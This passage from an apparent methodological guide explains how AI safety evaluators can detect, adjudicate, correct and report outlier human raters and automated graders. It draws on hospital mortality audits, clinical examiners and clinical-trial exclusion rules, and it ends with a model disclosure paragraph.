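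For example, suppose ten raters each judge a different random set of 100 responses and flag 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 20 of them. The expected rate is again 6%. If φ is calculated from all ten scores, it is 4.5, and the last rater's score falls from 5.9 to 5.9 ÷ √4.5, or 2.8, which is too low to count as an alarm. Winsorising one score at each end lowers φ to 1.15, and the same rater then scores 5.5. Winsorising changes only φ and the scores adjusted by it, so all ten raters stay on the panel and the average failure rate is still 7.2%.

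The mortality measure for English hospitals uses a variant. It divides the number of patients who died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge by the number expected from their age, sex, diagnosis and other characteristics. According to the Health and Social Care Information Centre's *SHMI specification* (2015), statisticians drop the top and bottom 10% of scores entirely when they calculate the limits, and then classify every hospital trust, including those they had dropped. (A trust is an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals.) With E as the expected number of deaths, the limits for the ratio are:

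limits = exp[±1.96 × √(1 ÷ E + τ²)]

In 2025 the average trust had about 2,400 deaths. Without τ, the upper limit for such a trust would be 1.04, so a trust with 5% more deaths than expected would exceed it. If τ were 0.1, the limit would be 1.22.

The May 2026 release of the *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers 118 trusts. Nine had more deaths than expected, eight had fewer, and 101 were within the expected range. NHS England publishes every trust's result and describes a high one as a "smoke alarm" that requires investigation, not as a measure of the quality of care. It also publishes results for trusts with incomplete records or many invalid diagnosis codes, and names them so that readers can treat their figures with caution.

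Seventeen of the 118 trusts (14%) fell outside the limits, although limits of this kind should leave only 5% outside. Some of the 17 probably do differ from the rest, but the method may also make the limits too narrow, because dropping the extremes removes part of the ordinary spread. The middle 80% of a normal distribution has only 44% of the full distribution's variance, and winsorising the outer tenths instead of dropping them leaves 68%. If all trusts were ordinary, about the same size and clearly overdispersed, the 2015 formulas would put roughly 19% of them outside the limits. Spiegelhalter and colleagues mention a factor that corrects for this, but they found that it made the limits rather wide, so it is not generally used.

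Limits that are too narrow do less harm when results outside them are checked than when they are deleted. An evaluator who uses the method to decide whom to exclude should therefore apply the correction. It would also help to repeat the calculation with different amounts of winsorising, as *Monitoring Digital Health Equity Across the Digital Front Door* did with 5% and 20% instead of 10%. With ten raters, 10% is only one rater at each end, so two strict raters would be enough to distort the estimate.

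Widening the limits can also hide a cause that the evaluator could have found. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* argues that analysts should first look for missing variables that explain the extra variation, and use statistical correction only as a last resort. If some raters received most of the chemistry prompts and chemistry responses fail more often, the evaluator should adjust for the subject. A larger τ would make those raters look normal, but it would also make careless raters harder to notice.

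### What the limits miss

Seaton, Barker and colleagues (2013), in *What is the probability of detecting poorly performing hospitals using funnel plots?*, warn that funnel plots will probably miss a poorly performing hospital if its expected number of deaths is small. The same is true of raters who have judged few responses. Suppose a rater's true flagging rate is 12%, twice the expected 6%, and chance is the only other source of variation. The rater has about an 8% chance of crossing the alarm limit after judging 20 responses and a 31% chance after 100, but is almost certain to cross it after 1,000. Being inside the limits is therefore weak evidence that a rater who has judged only a few responses flags at the expected rate. *Announcement of methodological changes to the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator* sets a minimum of 30 hospital stays for publishing a value.

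Seaton and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem in large hospitals, where the plot can flag a difference too small to matter. The same applies to automated graders, since they can judge any number of responses. A grader that flags 7% of 10,000 responses, when 6% is expected, is 4.2 standard errors from the expected rate. The plot would clearly mark it as an outlier, although the difference is only one percentage point.

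Even a large unit inside the limits may not be average. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a Dutch study of intensive care units from 2013 to 2023, found signs of systematic differences among units inside the widened limits. If raters differ in the same way, replacing one with another could change a failure rate even when neither would be listed as an outlier.

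The choice of method matters most for units near the outlier threshold. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, applied three methods that allow for overdispersion to two British heart audits. Among 41 hospitals that performed heart surgery, the methods together identified three outliers but agreed on only one. Among 88 hospitals that treated narrowed arteries with a catheter, they identified seven and agreed on two. The p-values were similar across methods, so most of the disagreements probably involved hospitals near the threshold.

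Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted deaths after emergency admission at 168 hospital trusts in the third quarter of 2006. Mid Staffordshire, later the subject of a public inquiry into poor care, was outside the alarm limits with the τ correction but inside them with the φ correction.

Testing many units at once also produces false alarms. In another of their examples, 16 of 168 trusts had changes in infection rates outside the 95% limits, when about eight would be expected by chance alone. With 50 raters, an evaluator should expect two or three to fall outside such limits in each round, even if all are equally strict and careful.

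The Healthcare Commission, an English regulator, tested its statistical screening by inspecting the trusts its data marked as highest risk and a random sample of the others. In 2006, inspectors rejected trusts' claims to meet a standard in 26% of cases in the high-risk group and 13% in the random one. The screening was useful, but inspectors would have missed many problems if they had visited only the trusts it flagged. Evaluators who re-examine the work of extreme raters could also re-examine the work of a few ordinary raters chosen at random. If they find nearly as many errors there, being extreme is a weak sign of poor work.

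### Bristol, and the patients most likely to die

Spiegelhalter and colleagues name the deaths of babies after heart surgery in Bristol among the scandals that led Britain to monitor clinical results more closely. The public inquiry, chaired by Ian Kennedy, estimated in 2001 that 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. The inquiry found that enough data had existed since the late 1980s to raise questions, but that it was unclear who in the health service was responsible for monitoring the quality of care.

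Removing Bristol as an outlier before calculating a national death rate would have made children's heart surgery in England look safer, even though the rate would have been correct for the remaining hospitals. Bristol's data were available, but the warning still went unheeded. HQIP's table of steps addresses that failure to act by specifying who is responsible for each step and its deadline.

An audit can miss a failure if it excludes the patients most likely to die, just as it can if it excludes a hospital. In a hypothetical audit, two hospitals each operate on 400 patients. With average care, low-risk patients have a 2.5% chance of dying after an operation and high-risk patients have a 20% chance.

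| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 360, of whom 9 died | 200, of whom 5 died |
| High-risk patients | 40, of whom 16 died | 200, of whom 40 died |
| Overall death rate | 6.3% | 11.3% |
| Deaths ÷ expected deaths | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| The same, without high-risk patients | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Hospital B's care is average, but its overall death rate makes it look worse than hospital A because it accepts more high-risk patients. Dividing each hospital's deaths by the number expected corrects this and shows that hospital A's high-risk patients died at twice the expected rate. Excluding the high-risk patients would make the two hospitals look the same and hide the problem at hospital A.

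HQIP requires audits to adjust for age, severity of disease, other illnesses and similar characteristics. If the adjustment works badly for a small group of very sick patients, there is a reasonable argument for excluding them, because a hospital that accepts them would look dangerous through no fault of its own. Reporting that group separately would protect the hospital without hiding the deaths. Some exclusions are harmless because they apply to a whole category everywhere. For example, the 2015 mortality specification leaves out day cases at every trust, whether or not the patient died.

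In an AI evaluation, the closest equivalent of a high-risk patient is a prompt likely to produce a dangerous or disputed response. An evaluator who drops every response the raters disagree on may remove most of the difficult cases, and the system could then look like hospital A in the last row.

### Extreme examiners

Clinical audits look for hospitals whose performance is extreme, but clinical examiners are a closer comparison for raters because they judge someone else's performance. McManus and colleagues estimated how strict each examiner was, while other researchers have looked for the few examiners whose marks are so far from the rest that the examination may be unfair.

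Bartman, Smee and Roy (2013), in *A method for identifying extreme OSCE examiners*, studied examiners in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where candidates move through a series of stations and an examiner at each one watches them perform a task, such as examining a patient. They called an examiner extreme if their average score was more than three standard deviations from the average of all examiners. Fuller, Homer and Pell (2017), in *Managing extremes of assessor judgement within the OSCE*, report that fewer than 0.3% of the examiners met this definition. A normal distribution would produce about the same share, so this figure alone is not evidence that extreme examiners are a separate group with something wrong with them.

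Fuller and colleagues consider any numerical definition of "extreme" arbitrary. They treat unusual marks as a reason to inspect the station, the mark sheets and the effect on candidates. They describe three cases from a British medical school where such an inspection led to a change. Each year group there has about 250 to 280 students, and up to 36 examiners may mark the same station in parallel sessions. One examiner scores each performance on a detailed checklist and also gives it an overall grade from "fail" to "excellent".

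| Problem | What the school did | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner filled in the checklist wrongly | Replaced the checklist marks, using the same examiner's grades | Two more students passed and one more failed |
| Examiner reversed the scale | Rescored the marks | Variance between groups fell from 76.4% to 39.3% |
| Examiners' marks at a resit station could not be reconciled | Withdrew the station | Not stated |

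In the first case, four of the 21 stations in a third-year examination had poor statistics, and the staff traced all four to one experienced consultant. He had given very low checklist marks but ordinary overall grades. He agreed to discuss the problem but could not explain why he had filled in the checklist incorrectly. The school kept his grades and replaced his checklist marks. For example, a student he had graded "good pass" received the average checklist mark of other students with that grade at the same station.

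The correction also affected students he had never examined. The school calculates the pass mark for a station from the relationship between all the checklist marks and grades, so raising his marks changed the pass mark for everyone. At one station, the pass mark rose from 23 to 25, and the number of students who failed the station rose from 25 to 27. Across the whole examination, two students went from failing to passing and one from passing to failing. The reliability coefficient rose only from 0.74 to 0.75, so it would have been a poor way to judge whether the correction mattered.

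In the second, easier case, an experienced examiner marked two groups of students in one morning, giving low scores for good performance and high scores for poor performance. The mark sheets suggested that the examiner had reversed the scale, and the examiner confirmed it. Rescoring recovered the examiner's real judgments, so the school lost no information. Fuller and colleagues don't report how many passes changed.

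In the third case, 33 weaker students took a second round of testing in three parallel groups. At a station about a complicated consultation, one examiner gave nearly all students the same mark, and another marked consistently lower than the other two. Differences between the groups accounted for 81% of the variance. The correlation between checklist marks and grades was only −0.036, so the school couldn't use one to correct the other as it had in the first case. It removed the station from every student's result.

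No two examiners in this case marked the same students, so it was impossible to tell from the marks whether an examiner was strict or had a weaker group. The station had worked well in earlier examinations, and all the examiners were experienced and had been briefed. Withdrawing the station treated the students alike but left the examination without a test of that skill. The equivalent in an AI evaluation would be to delete every rating for one kind of harm, and the evaluator could then no longer report a result for that harm.

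Fuller and colleagues also found examiners who looked extreme but whose marks the school did not change. In the first two cases, several other examiners gave almost every student full or nearly full checklist marks, but their overall grades still separated strong students from weak ones. The problem was the checklist, which gave marks for steps that nearly all students could complete. The school revised the checklist in the first case, and the station worked better in a later examination. If staff had looked only at checklist marks, they might have removed several competent examiners and kept the bad checklist.

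One part of the school's procedure would be risky for an AI developer. Before deciding how to fix a problem, the staff calculate how each option would change individual passes and failures. In the first case, they also consulted an external examiner and student representatives, and the school gained nothing obvious from passing one student rather than another. But a developer who can see which correction brings the failure rate under the limit has an interest in choosing that one.

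### Where the comparison holds and fails

The audits and the medical school both treat an extreme result as a reason to check the records and talk to the person concerned. Neither deletes a result because it is far from the average. Both correct proven errors, even when the correction makes little difference. When an extreme result has an explanation other than an error, the audits publish that explanation. Evaluators can copy all of these practices directly.

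But an audit's outlier is the party being judged, while an extreme rater is part of the measuring instrument. The audit set out to count Hospital A's deaths, so removing them makes the audit wrong. A rater's flags are only evidence about a system. If a rater wasn't paying attention, removing the ratings doesn't change how the system really failed, and keeping them makes the measurement worse. HQIP's rule that only corrected data can clear an outlier is therefore too strict for raters in one respect. The records hold no correct version of a careless rating, so an evaluator with good evidence of carelessness needs to be able to discard it.

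The expected value also means something different for hospitals and raters. A hospital's deaths can be counted without reference to other hospitals, and the average only helps to decide how many deaths are unusual. For raters, the average is usually made up of other raters' opinions, which may be wrong.

Clinical audits focus mostly on high death rates, since unusually low ones seldom prompt an official letter. Evaluators need to investigate both extremes, because a rater who flags nothing could be letting dangerous responses through. If the expected rate is 6%, flagging 0 of 100 responses is only 2.5 standard errors below it, while flagging 20 is 5.9 above. Evaluators who used the same cut-off on both sides would investigate the strict rater but not the lenient one.

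Evaluators have an advantage over clinical auditors and examiners because an AI system's responses remain on file exactly as the first raters saw them. Auditors cannot repeat an operation, and Fuller and colleagues consider it impractical to re-examine a whole year group. If an extreme rater flagged 14 responses that nobody else did, the evaluator can give those 14 to new raters, often within a day.

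## Deciding whether to exclude a rater, and reporting the decision

New judgments of the 14 responses can show whether they are dangerous, but the evaluator still has to decide what to do with the tenth rater's other ratings. In an evaluation with many thousands of responses, evaluators may not have time to judge every disputed one again, so they need a rule for removing raters. There are strong arguments for and against removal.

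### The case for removing a rater

Careless raters are common. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets that still included people whom earlier quality checks had marked as spammers. They were 19 of the 123 raters in DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people judged for safety, and 40 of the 207 people in a survey of crowd workers. Removing the 19 from DICES leaves 104 raters, the same number as in its other version. If the checks were right, the spammers' answers don't reflect a minority view about safety, and counting them only makes the failure rate less accurate.

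Other raters are mistaken or dishonest: they may have used an old rubric, or may secretly work for a competitor and flag borderline responses on purpose. On a panel of three, a rater who flags everything raises a failure rate of 6% to 37%. An evaluator who never removed anyone would let any such rater block a release, and developers would have good reason to ignore the result.

Arguably, no rater should decide a release alone, even an honest one, but the tenth rater does here. Removing any one of the other nine leaves the average between 7.3% and 7.8%, still above the 7% limit, so whether the system passes depends on whether the tenth rater happened to be on the panel.

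### The case against

In safety work, a response that only one rater flags may be the most important finding, and that rater may be the one best qualified to judge it. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of coded language that most annotators miss and that only members of the targeted group may notice.

Filters that look only at the ratings are bad at distinguishing spammers from people who genuinely disagree. Fleisig and colleagues tested three common ones, including a filter based on each person's average agreement with the others. The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. Once they removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine raters. In the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer.

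Wrongly removing an expert may do more harm than wrongly keeping a careless rater. It may put a dangerous system into use with a reassuringly low failure rate, whereas a careless rater's flags may delay a release while someone checks them.

The first argument concerns ratings the evaluator knows are bad, and the second concerns ratings the evaluator knows only to be unusual. The evaluator has to look at the reason for removal to tell which case applies.

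### Reasons that don't depend on the direction of the ratings

A good reason to exclude a rater would apply equally if the unusual ratings had been in the opposite direction. If the evaluator would have kept the tenth rater on the same evidence after 14 surprising passes instead of flags, the flags are the real reason for the removal.

| Reason for removal | Does it apply equally to strict and lenient raters? |
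|---|---|
| Judged most pages of text in under five seconds | Yes |
| Hid a job with the developer or a competitor | Yes |
| Used an old rubric | Yes |
| Missed several attention items | Only if some items are clearly safe and others clearly unsafe |
| Agreed too rarely with the majority | No, if failures are rare |
| Failure rate far from the average | No, because a rate of 6% can rise by 94 points but fall by only 6 |

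Attention items are easy to design badly. If all ten are obviously dangerous responses, a rater who flags everything without reading gets a perfect score, and the test can catch only lenient raters.

A reason for excluding a rater can pass this test and still be a pretext. Suppose an evaluator has six independent checks for carelessness, and a careful rater fails each one 5% of the time by chance. If the evaluator runs the checks only on the strictest rater, and that rater is always careful, there is still a 26% chance that the rater will fail at least one, which the evaluator could cite as a reason for removal.

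Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who turn out not to qualify for a trial. The European medicines regulator's guidance, *Statistical principles for clinical trials* (EMEA, 2006), says that researchers can exclude such patients without risk of bias only if they meet four conditions. They must measure the criterion before assigning treatments, detect violations completely objectively, check every patient equally closely, and exclude every patient found to violate the criterion. For raters, equal scrutiny means running the checks on all ten. If three used the old rubric, the evaluator should treat all three alike, including any whose totals look ordinary.

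### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

Regulators are especially strict about bioequivalence studies, which test whether two versions of a medicine deliver the drug into the blood in the same way. A volunteer who vomits soon after taking a tablet may have misleading blood levels. EMA's *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024) therefore accepts vomiting as a possible reason to remove data if it happens within twice the expected time to peak concentration. The study plan should specify such reasons in advance, and researchers should document most exclusions before the laboratory analyses the samples, when nobody knows whether removing the volunteer would help the product. *Outliers in Bioequivalence* (Schütz, 2020) quotes the underlying principle from earlier guidance that the rules should be independent of treatment and outcome.

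An evaluator can decide which raters to exclude while the AI system's failure rates are still hidden. One person can check response times, attention items and repeated items, and pass on only a list of the raters who failed these checks. It also helps to pre-register the exclusion rule by depositing a dated copy before rating begins. For clinical trials, EMEA asks for formal records of when researchers finalised their analysis plan and when they learned who had received which treatment. An evaluator could similarly record when the exclusion rule was set and when anyone first saw a failure rate.

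The threshold for exclusion should allow for the size of the panel. A careful rater who misses 3% of attention items will rarely miss two out of ten. But if the rule excludes anyone who does, a panel of ten such raters has a 30% chance of losing at least one. Raising the threshold to three misses lowers that chance to about 3%.

A rule can also limit how many raters are removed. *Rules acc. to Health Canada*, a forum post, quotes a Canadian rule that let researchers treat at most 5% of subjects as outliers, or one subject in a study of 20 or fewer. They had to follow their outlier procedure whether or not the results met the standard. According to Health Canada's *Notice to stakeholders*, studies submitted after 27 December 2025 should follow the newer international guideline. Such a limit makes sense for raters who are merely unusual, but less sense for those proven careless. If a panel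 has three careless raters, the evaluator should exclude all three and then ask what went wrong with recruitment.

If researchers set no rule for outliers in advance, EMEA tells them to run one analysis with the actual values and at least one that removes or reduces the outliers' effect, then discuss the difference. An evaluator who set no such rule should report the result with all raters as the main one, unless adjudication provides a better one.

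### Correcting ratings before discarding them

When a rater fails a check or has an extreme total, the evaluator should look for the cause. Some causes can be fixed. If a rater read the scale backwards, the evaluator can reverse the scores, as the medical school did with its examiner's marks. A rater who used an old rubric can be asked to rate the responses again with the current one.

The rater may know what happened and is worth asking, but an explanation given only after someone has seen the results is weaker evidence than a record made at the time. *Outliers*, another forum post, quotes guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that rules out removing data solely because they are statistical outliers. Companies can remove outliers only if documentation from the time shows a protocol violation, and must still submit every subject's data.

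### Two endings to the ten-rater example

Adjudication is a fresh judgment of disputed responses by people who don't know who gave which rating. The evaluator should send the adjudicators every response with at least one flag, not only the 14 that the tenth rater alone flagged. The other nine raters flagged at least two responses that most of the panel passed. If they flagged exactly two such responses, 22 responses have at least one flag. Adding 22 that nobody flagged keeps the adjudicators from assuming that everything they see is suspect.

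If the adjudicators confirm the six responses that most raters flagged, and pass the two others and all 22 unflagged ones, the result depends on the remaining 14.

| | 11 of the 14 confirmed | 1 of the 14 confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failures | 17 in 100 | 7 in 100 |
| 95% interval, allowing for the choice of prompts | 11% to 26% | 3% to 14% |
| Average of all ten raters | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Average without the tenth rater | 6.0% | 6.0% |
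| Tenth rater's mistaken flags | 3 | 13 |

In the first ending, the system is far over the limit, and excluding the tenth rater would have hidden 11 of its 17 failures. Keeping the rater and averaging all ten results would still have given less than half the true rate, because the other nine raters missed those 11 failures.

In the second ending, the tenth rater's severity was mostly error. But this rater found one failure that everyone else missed, so the correct failure rate is 7%, not 6%. The system just meets a limit of 7%, but the interval shows that 100 prompts are too few for a confident pass.

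Both endings assume that no failure was missed by all ten raters. Finding no failures in 22 of the 78 unflagged responses is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with as many as eight among the other 56. With only 100 responses, the evaluator could have all of them adjudicated. In a larger evaluation, adjudicating a random sample of unflagged responses would at least put an upper bound on the number of failures the whole panel missed.

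### When adjudicators share the majority's blind spot

The second ending could also happen if all 14 responses were dangerous. If only one in five potential adjudicators recognises the danger, a majority vote of three adjudicators will confirm only one or two of the 14 on average. Adjudicators from the same pool as the original raters may repeat their mistake.

The best protection is to choose adjudicators for their knowledge of the subject, and choosing them because they usually agree with the panel makes the problem worse. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a similar effect in the marking of Thai bar examinations. Examiner A gave one disputed answer 1 mark, while B and C gave it 7 and 8. Selecting an automated grader by its agreement with the three examiners' average would tend to exclude one that read the rules as A did, since B and C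 make up two thirds of that average.

Adjudicators can also use the flagging rater's written reasons, giving one verdict before reading them and another after. If the rater cites a fact that someone can confirm, that fact should outweigh a majority vote. To test the adjudicators, the evaluator can add a few responses of the same kind that are known to be dangerous. Adjudicators who rate these as safe aren't qualified to clear the others.

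In the Thai case, the dispute was about something the marking rules didn't cover. More expertise can't resolve this kind of dispute, because someone has to decide what the rule should be. Until then, the evaluator can count the unresolved responses both ways and report the range.

Language models from different companies are not necessarily independent adjudicators. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. Three inexpensive models from three companies all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the pairs where each picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Each pair had only one human vote, so some of these cases probably reflect an unusual human vote rather than an error the models shared, and the data can't show how many.

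### Keeping, adjusting, reweighting or removing

If adjudication supports a rater's unusual flags, the evaluator should keep the rater and check whether the others missed problems. If most of the extra flags are wrong, adjusting for the rater's severity may be better than removing the rater, but only in some designs. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of team creativity, the four human raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but adjusting for severity left the teams' scores unchanged because every rater scored every submission.

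Adjustment changes the results more when the raters change over time, as in the study of the job-interview agent. The improvement in that study appeared only after adjustment, so Zhang and Esposito's evidence from outside the ratings is useful. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This fits the adjusted trend better than the flat raw one, though it doesn't prove that the adjustment was right.

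Reweighting keeps a rater's judgments but gives them less weight. If the tenth rater's ratings get half weight, the panel's average is 6.7% and the system passes. It passes with any weight below about 0.69. Reweighting is therefore partial exclusion, and the evaluator should base the weights on a measure such as performance on known responses, and set them before seeing how they affect the result.

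Researchers can also use statistical models to try to separate careless raters from groups who share a different view. In simulations for *NUTMEG* (2025), one such model recovered most of the correct labels but was less accurate for the minority group. Some items had too few minority raters to tell disagreement from spam. A lone dissenter on a panel of ten is an extreme case of this problem, so no such model can replace adjudication there.

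Removing a rater is right when their ratings contain no usable information and nobody can repair them. The evaluator should still have someone adjudicate the items that only the removed rater flagged, because even a careless rater can be right by accident.

Whatever they decide, evaluators should run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation under other defensible choices. Leaving out each rater in turn is better than leaving out only the suspect rater, since it shows whether the result depends on any other rater. Evaluators can also easily publish each rater's own result. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* reports that each of the four raters favoured the AI, by 0.64 to 2.34 points, so readers can see that removing raters could not have reversed the finding.

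### Lenient raters

The same rule must apply to raters who flag too little, even though removing them raises the failure rate. Suppose nine raters flag 66 responses between them, and the tenth approves all 100 without reading them. The average failure rate is 6.6% with the tenth rater and 7.3% without, so keeping this rater lets the system pass.

When failures are rare, "safe" is the most common answer, so evaluators are less likely to notice a rater who always gives it. Fleisig and colleagues found that most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and that those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Most of the filters they tested were poor at catching simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer.

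Adjudicators can't assess a lenient rater by reviewing flags that only that rater raised, because there are none. The evaluator can instead send them the responses that this rater passed and most others flagged, but there may be only six or seven. Adding 20 responses already known to fail to every rater's work gives much better evidence. A rater who passes all 20 has either not read them or not understood the task.

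### Automated graders

Dropping a language model as a grader after seeing its scores is also exclusion, though it may not feel like it because trying another model takes minutes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models as judges of whether answers were correct and found that switching models could change leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points.

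Checking model graders against human ratings doesn't necessarily prevent an evaluator from choosing a lenient one. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), several language models scored essays, and their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet their severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. On one set of essays, the models' severity varied by 15% to 33% of the score range, compared with 1% or less for pairs of trained human raters. An evaluator could try several graders with similar correlations, keep the most lenient, and truthfully report that the grader had passed validation.

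Han and Kim show how to disclose a dropped judge. They had registered six model judges but used five, because they didn't open the extra hosting account that the sixth needed. That reason is unrelated to the sixth judge's verdicts, but they also disclose that they decided after seeing results from three of the other judges.

Their data also show how such a choice could change a result. They had predicted that the typical judge would rank nine chatbots much as people did, with a median rank correlation above 0.8. The five judges' correlations were 0.167, 0.667, 0.667, 0.889 and 0.889, so the median was 0.667 and the prediction failed. Leaving out the worst judge raises the median to 0.778, which is still too low. Also leaving out one of the two judges at 0.667 raises it to 0.889, and the prediction succeeds.

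Instead of dropping a grader, an evaluator can require two graders to agree. The judge with the correlation of 0.167 reached a clear conclusion on 14 of 23 comparisons between chatbots and matched the human votes on seven. When Han and Kim required a second judge from another company to agree, seven of the eight remaining conclusions were right, but the other 15 comparisons had no conclusion. Requiring agreement did not improve the results when both judges were already good.

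Because software can score the same responses again cheaply, evaluators have little excuse for reporting only one grader's result. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) keeps the responses fixed and varies the judge to test whether a result holds. An evaluator could publish the failure rate from every grader tried, including discarded ones, along with the number of responses each refused to judge. An evaluator who changes the grader after seeing results can report the new figure as an extra analysis but should not substitute it for the planned one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) applies the same principle to changes in a study's main outcome.

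### What to report

In 2011, Kottner and colleagues proposed the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), a checklist for health researchers. *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* is a version for a journal's authors. The 15 items include the planned number of raters, the number included, their training and experience, whether they worked independently, and the uncertainty of the results. If a study planned for ten raters and included nine, a reader can see that one is missing, but no item covers who removed that rater, when, or why. The STREAM standard for AI reports has the same gap.

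*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* suggests adding an item on how researchers defined the correct diagnosis. The equivalent in a safety evaluation is to state who adjudicated and how they decided.

At a minimum, a developer should disclose how many raters it recruited and removed, the exclusion rule and its date, the reason for each removal, the result with and without the removed raters, and what happened to the responses that only they had flagged. The example below does this in one paragraph, using the second ending and assuming that the tenth rater failed an attention test.

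> We recruited ten raters, who independently judged the same 100 responses. On 2 March, before rating began, we registered a rule to remove anyone who missed three or more of ten attention items, five clearly safe and five clearly unsafe. Rater 10 missed four, two safe and two unsafe, and no one else missed more than one. We removed Rater 10 on 16 March, before calculating any failure rates. The average failure rate is 7.4% with Rater 10 (95% interval 4.1% to 10.7%) and 6.0% without (5.1% to 6.9%). Three specialists then judged the 22 responses that any rater had flagged and 22 that nobody had, without knowing who had flagged what. They confirmed seven failures, including one of the 14 that only Rater 10 had flagged, and found none among the unflagged responses. Our headline failure rate is therefore 7%, which is our release limit. Its 95% interval, 3% to 14%, accounts for the choice of prompts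 but not the choice of specialists. We have published every rating, including Rater 10's.
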